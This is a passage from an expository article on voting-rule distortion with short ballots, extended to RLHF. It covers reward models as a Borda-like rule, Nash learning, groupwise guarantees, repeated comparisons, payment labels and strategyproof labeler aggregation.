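Choosing the winner by lottery removes this problem. Electing the favourite of a randomly chosen voter also takes about ten bits, and its distortion is below 3. Each voter's distance to the winner is at most their own distance to the best candidate plus twice the chosen voter's distance to that candidate. Averaged over all voters and all random choices, this bound is three times the optimum.

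Without a lottery, voters can send longer lists. Kempe proved that a voting rule can keep distortion to at most 79m/j if each voter ranks their top j candidates. Anagnostides and Fotakis lowered this bound to 6m/j + 1 in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (2021).

Larger committees can be harder to choose well when preferences are based on distances, the reverse of what Mandal found. In *On the Distortion of Committee Election with 1-Euclidean Preferences*, Fotakis, Gourvès and Patsilinakos (2025) placed voters and candidates on a line and allowed a few queries for exact distances in addition to rankings. They proved that for committees of k ≥ 3, distortion is unbounded with k − 3 or fewer queries, while order k log n queries make it constant. When values sum to 1, even a random committee gets at least k/m of the best welfare, but with distances the best total can be close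 to zero, so a committee that misses one distant group of voters can be arbitrarily worse.

Another way to shorten ballots is to vote in several rounds and let later questions depend on other voters' answers. Mandal's model does not allow this. Plurality Veto, a rule from 2022, works this way and starts by giving each candidate one point for every voter who ranks them first. Voters then take turns removing a point from their least favourite candidate who still has any, and the last candidate with points wins. The distortion is 3, the best possible for a deterministic rule that uses rankings, and each voter sends only order log m bits. However, the voters must act one after another, so the number of rounds grows with the number of voters.

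Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, use only two rounds. Voters name their favourites in a poll, then fill in approval ballots informed by its results. This protocol has a distortion of 2 + √5, about 4.24, and the second ballot takes about m bits.

In *Tree Plurality Veto*, Chen, Cheng and Wang (October 2026) showed how voters can send fewer bits by using more rounds. Voters first name their favourites, and those with the same favourite form a group, which becomes a leaf of a tree. At each branching point, the voters below it rank the winners from the branches, and Plurality Veto chooses among them. All the elections at one level are held at the same time. Each level adds at most 2 to the distortion, so the distortion after r rounds is at most 2r − 1.

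Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and each is somebody's favourite. With three rounds, a voter names a favourite in one and ranks up to 32 candidates in each of the other two. This takes about 245 bits and guarantees a distortion of at most 5. With four rounds, a voter names a favourite in one and ranks up to ten candidates in each of the other three. This takes about 75 bits, less than a hundredth of a full ranking, and guarantees a distortion of at most 7. People could fill in either of these ballots, unlike a sketch.

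## Coarse human feedback for AI systems

Developers of language models collect very large numbers of one-bit ballots for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each ballot records which of two outputs for the same prompt a person prefers. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives every output a score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs while staying close to a reference policy, the model before this training.

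NeurIPS (2019) accepted the first of Mandal's two papers and encouraged him and his coauthors to connect it explicitly to AI and machine learning. They open the published version with AI systems that make decisions in areas such as criminal justice, and suggest designing such systems to aggregate people's opinions. They do not discuss training a system on people's answers.

Mandal's theorems seem not to apply directly to RLHF, although this is an inference from comparing the two settings and not a published result. RLHF breaks two of his assumptions. Annotators compare different pairs instead of answering a common question, and their answers are noisy, so the same person may choose differently on another day. Under Mandal's assumptions, a deterministic rule has unbounded distortion when ballots are shorter than log m bits, so one bit would not be enough.

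The number of alternatives, m, is another obstacle. Even if outputs were limited to 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there would be 10^60 of them, and a requirement of m/d bits per ballot would be meaningless. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) write in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* that bounds in m "have little bite" in such settings.

### Counting features instead of outputs

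Ge and colleagues describe each output by its amounts of F features, which are non-negative and sum to 1. Each voter has F weights that also sum to 1, and values an output at the weighted sum of its feature amounts. If every output has a single feature of its own, this is Mandal's model with F = m.

Their deterministic rule shortlists, for each feature, the output with the most of it, and then holds a plurality vote among these finalists. Every voter gives some feature a weight of at least 1/F. The finalist for that feature has at least 1/F of it, provided the available outputs are varied enough that some mixture of them matches the voter's weights. Each voter's favourite finalist is therefore worth at least 1/F² to them. The winner gets at least n/F votes, so its welfare is at least n/F³, while no output's welfare can exceed n. The distortion is thus at most of order F³, however many outputs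 there are. A lottery achieves order √F, which is the best possible.

Adding near-copies of an output leaves F unchanged, which is useful because language models can phrase the same answer in many ways. But the guarantees are weak when F is large. With 4,096 features, √F is 64 and F³ is about 69 billion. The lottery also requires noise-free rankings of the outputs, which annotators do not provide.

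### What noise reveals

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, removed m from the bounds by making use of the noise. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every output, with no requirement that these sum to 1, and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model:

chance that a user prefers x to y = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The inverse temperature β measures how closely users' answers follow their utilities. With β = 5, a user whose utilities for two outputs differ by 0.1 chooses the better one 62 percent of the time, and a user whose utilities differ by 1 chooses it 99 percent of the time. Without noise, both would always choose it. Noisy answers from many users therefore contain information about how strongly people prefer one output, as random votes do in Caragiannis and Procaccia's scheme.

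In that scheme the chance of a vote is exactly proportional to the voter's value, but the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out, so strong preferences count for too little. With β = 5, a preference ten times as strong moves the chance only four times as far from 50 percent, by 49 points instead of 12.

Gölz and colleagues define the distortion of a training method as the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. A policy assigns probabilities to the possible outputs, and it is permitted if it differs from the reference policy by less than a set limit, measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The definition takes the worst case over user populations, reference policies and limits, and assumes unlimited comparisons.

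If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible outputs. The following example, with β = 5, shows why. About 20 percent of users value output *a* at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80 percent value *a* at 0 and everything else at 0.1. When users compare *a* with another output, the minority almost always chooses *a*, and 62 percent of the majority choose the other one. With the right group sizes, *a* wins exactly half of the time. All other comparisons are even too, because everyone is indifferent between the remaining outputs. The answers look like coin flips, and a method can find *a* only by luck. Yet *a* has an average utility of 0.2, about 2.5 times that of any other output.

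| β | Choose the better output if utilities differ by 0.1 | Choose it if they differ by 1 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper bound for RLHF with no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Noisier answers thus allow lower distortion, but each reveals less, so training needs more of them. More outputs also require more data. If comparisons cover m outputs equally often, the guarantees of Gölz and colleagues become informative only when there are well over m² users. In practice, a reward model has to generalize to outputs that people never saw, a problem that Gölz and colleagues set aside.

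### RLHF as a voting rule

RLHF is closely related to the Borda rule. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) consider a reward model that can give each output any score and has unlimited data. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each output equals the actual one. The predicted rate rises with the score, so the scores rank outputs by their win rates against a randomly drawn competitor, which is the Borda order. Without a KL limit, RLHF puts all probability on the Borda winner.

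The Borda rule has unbounded distortion with exact rankings. Gölz and colleagues proved that, under Bradley-Terry noise, its distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable distortion, and at least about β when β is large.

The rule also has a weakness specific to generated text. Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies of one output can change the scores of the others, because each output is scored against the rest of the sample. One remedy gives less weight to outputs that resemble many others, but developers must then decide which outputs count as similar. According to the survey, many developers also reduce the judgments for each pair to a majority label before training. This discards the vote shares, which are the only indication in the data of how strong people's preferences are.

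Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the unavoidable distortion exactly. It does not use the scores and instead treats training as a game between two policies, in which a policy gains when users prefer its outputs. The method chooses a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average. Without a KL limit, the method is an older voting rule called maximal lotteries.

The proof is short. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a user prefers x to y exceeds one half by at most β(u(x)/4 − ℓu(y)), where βℓ is the slope of the line joining the model's probability curve at utility differences of 0 and 1. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best permitted policy, so this expression cannot be negative on average. The Nash policy's utility is therefore at least 4ℓ times the best possible, so its distortion is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals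 the unavoidable distortion. The argument holds for any reference policy, any KL limit and any choice of pairs.

### The dispute over RLHF

The KL limit can make RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues constructed a case with three outputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially in β. A tiny minority of users values *b* at 1 and the other two at 0. Everyone else values *c* at 1, *a* at 1/β and *b* at 0. Nearly all comparisons are between *c* and either *a* or *b*, and *c* usually wins. But the minority's votes can raise *b*'s win rate against *c* slightly above *a*'s, so *b* scores higher than *a*. With β = 10, a minority of about 0.016 percent is enough, and *a*'s average utility is then about 640 times *b*'s.

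The reward model gives *c* the highest score, but the reference policy almost never produces *c*, so the KL limit prevents the trained model from producing it much more often. The reference policy produces *a* and *b* equally often, so RLHF moves nearly all the probability to *b* without exceeding the limit.

In this example, people mostly judge an output that the model will rarely produce. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared outputs come from the reference policy. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, answered that RLHF's distortion is then of order β, within a constant factor of the optimum. Nika Haghtalab coauthored both papers.

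Oko and colleagues also measured the effect of a mismatch between an output's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency under the reference policy. In what they call a representative regime, distortion is of order βB up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of the first frequency to the second. A millionfold difference requires a B of only about 14. In a plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, they describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

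Their analysis covers RLHF with reward clipping, which limits the range of the scores, while Gölz and colleagues studied RLHF without clipping. The two papers are compatible, and together they strongly support asking people to compare outputs from the model about to be trained. Developers who reuse comparisons of other models' outputs may create the mismatch. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in either case.

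Public leaderboards can have a similar problem. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous AI models, and the site ranks the models by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to the votes. According to Gölz and colleagues, its top model could be about β times less useful on average than another model on the list. The gap may have no limit if pairs are chosen unevenly, and the site does show new and highly ranked models more often.

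### Guarantees for groups

A policy with high average utility may still serve some groups badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used the fact that a chatbot often has some information about its users and can treat them differently. If groups do not overlap, developers can run Nash learning separately for each one. K overlapping groups can produce up to 2^K combinations of memberships, too many to run it separately for each.

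Their algorithm, GLHF, keeps one policy for each group and gives every user a weighted mixture of the policies for the groups they belong to. After each comparison a user makes, it updates the policies and weights of all that user's groups. With enough data, each group's distortion, measured against the best single policy for that group, is at most the unavoidable value for the whole population. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of K, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite output and the KL limit allows the model to always produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

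Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. It used one simulated comparison per person in the training data and each person's membership in six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. Its distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population.

The untrained reference policy, which served each coffee equally often, scored 1.12. Nash learning raised the average utility of the population but left several groups worse off than no training, and GLHF's advantage over no training was small. The answers in this test contained no noise, and the theoretical bound is infinite in that case. With β = 4, the figures were 1.093 and 1.267. GLHF's advantage over no training was much larger in a second test, in which a language model playing different personas rated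 six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. GLHF scored 1.07 there, Nash learning 1.36 and the untrained policy 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

### More than one bit per person

The unavoidable distortion applies when each user makes a single comparison. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) studied what further bits would add by letting each user repeat the same comparison. They proved that order log(1/Δ) repetitions are necessary and sufficient to rank AI models correctly by average utility, where Δ is the smallest gap between two models' averages. For a gap of 0.01, the number of repetitions is about 5 times a constant that depends on β.

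The result depends on how the answers are combined. The obvious method estimates each user's utility difference, limits the estimates to the possible range of −1 to 1, and averages them. If the true difference is 1, the estimates can only be too low, so the errors do not cancel out across users. This method needs on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions, which is 10,000 for a gap Δ of 0.01, ignoring constant factors. Aiyer and Shao corrected the bias by estimating the difference as (H(W) − H(R − W))/β, where one model wins W of R repetitions and H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. The bias of this estimate shrinks exponentially as R grows. Another of their algorithms varies the number of repetitions at random and needs only a constant number on average, although some users must still answer on the order of log(1/Δ) times.

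All of this requires a user's repeated answers to be independent. People who remember what they chose will probably choose it again, in which case the extra bits add no information. Repetition is also rare in existing data. An early Chatbot Arena dataset contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Changing what each annotator is asked may work better. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, if those preferences have a suitably simple structure. In another model, asking each annotator for the best of three outputs is enough, and the answer takes about 1.6 bits.

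### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked for cardinal information directly. Five labelers produced more than 25,000 labels, each stating how much they would pay to replace one output with a better one. The labelers informally reported that each label took 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain comparison. Even if they distinguished only 16 amounts in each direction, a label would carry five bits instead of one, so the number of bits is again a poor guide to effort.

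Whitfill and Slocum doubt that noise in people's choices can reveal how strong their preferences are. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. This objection concerns the central assumption of Gölz and colleagues, whose guarantees hold only if people choose less consistently when less is at stake.

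Training on the payment labels reduced the squared error in predicting held-out payments by 56 percent, compared with training on choices alone. This shows that the labels contain consistent information that the choices lack, but not that payments measure utility better, since the error was itself measured against payments.

A more direct test used pairs of simple models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83 percent. In full training of a language model, the two methods produced the preferred output about equally often (51.6 and 51.1 percent). The model trained on payments did better on substantive differences and worse on stylistic ones.

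These results do not solve the voting problem, because Whitfill and Slocum interpret the labels as a single developer's preferences and explicitly leave aside how to combine the preferences of different people. Stated payments are hard to compare between people, because a rich person may offer more for an improvement that matters less to them. Whitfill and Slocum remove differences in scale by dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. Like Mandal's assumption that values sum to 1, this also removes real differences in how much people have at stake. The labelers also never paid the amounts they stated, so they could exaggerate at no cost.

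### Strategic annotators

Mandal returned to strategic voting, which a reviewer had found missing from the 2019 paper, in his work on RLHF. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan, Mandal and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no labeler can ever gain by misreporting, welfare with k labelers can be as low as 1/k of the optimum. The loss is much smaller in ordinary ranked voting, where Ebadian and colleagues report that the harmonic rule, whose distortion is close to the best possible, is strategyproof. For RLHF, Mandal and his coauthors propose estimating each labeler's reward function separately and combining the estimates with a median. Under further assumptions about the available policies and the data, labelers then have little to gain from lying, and the result approaches the optimum as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow.
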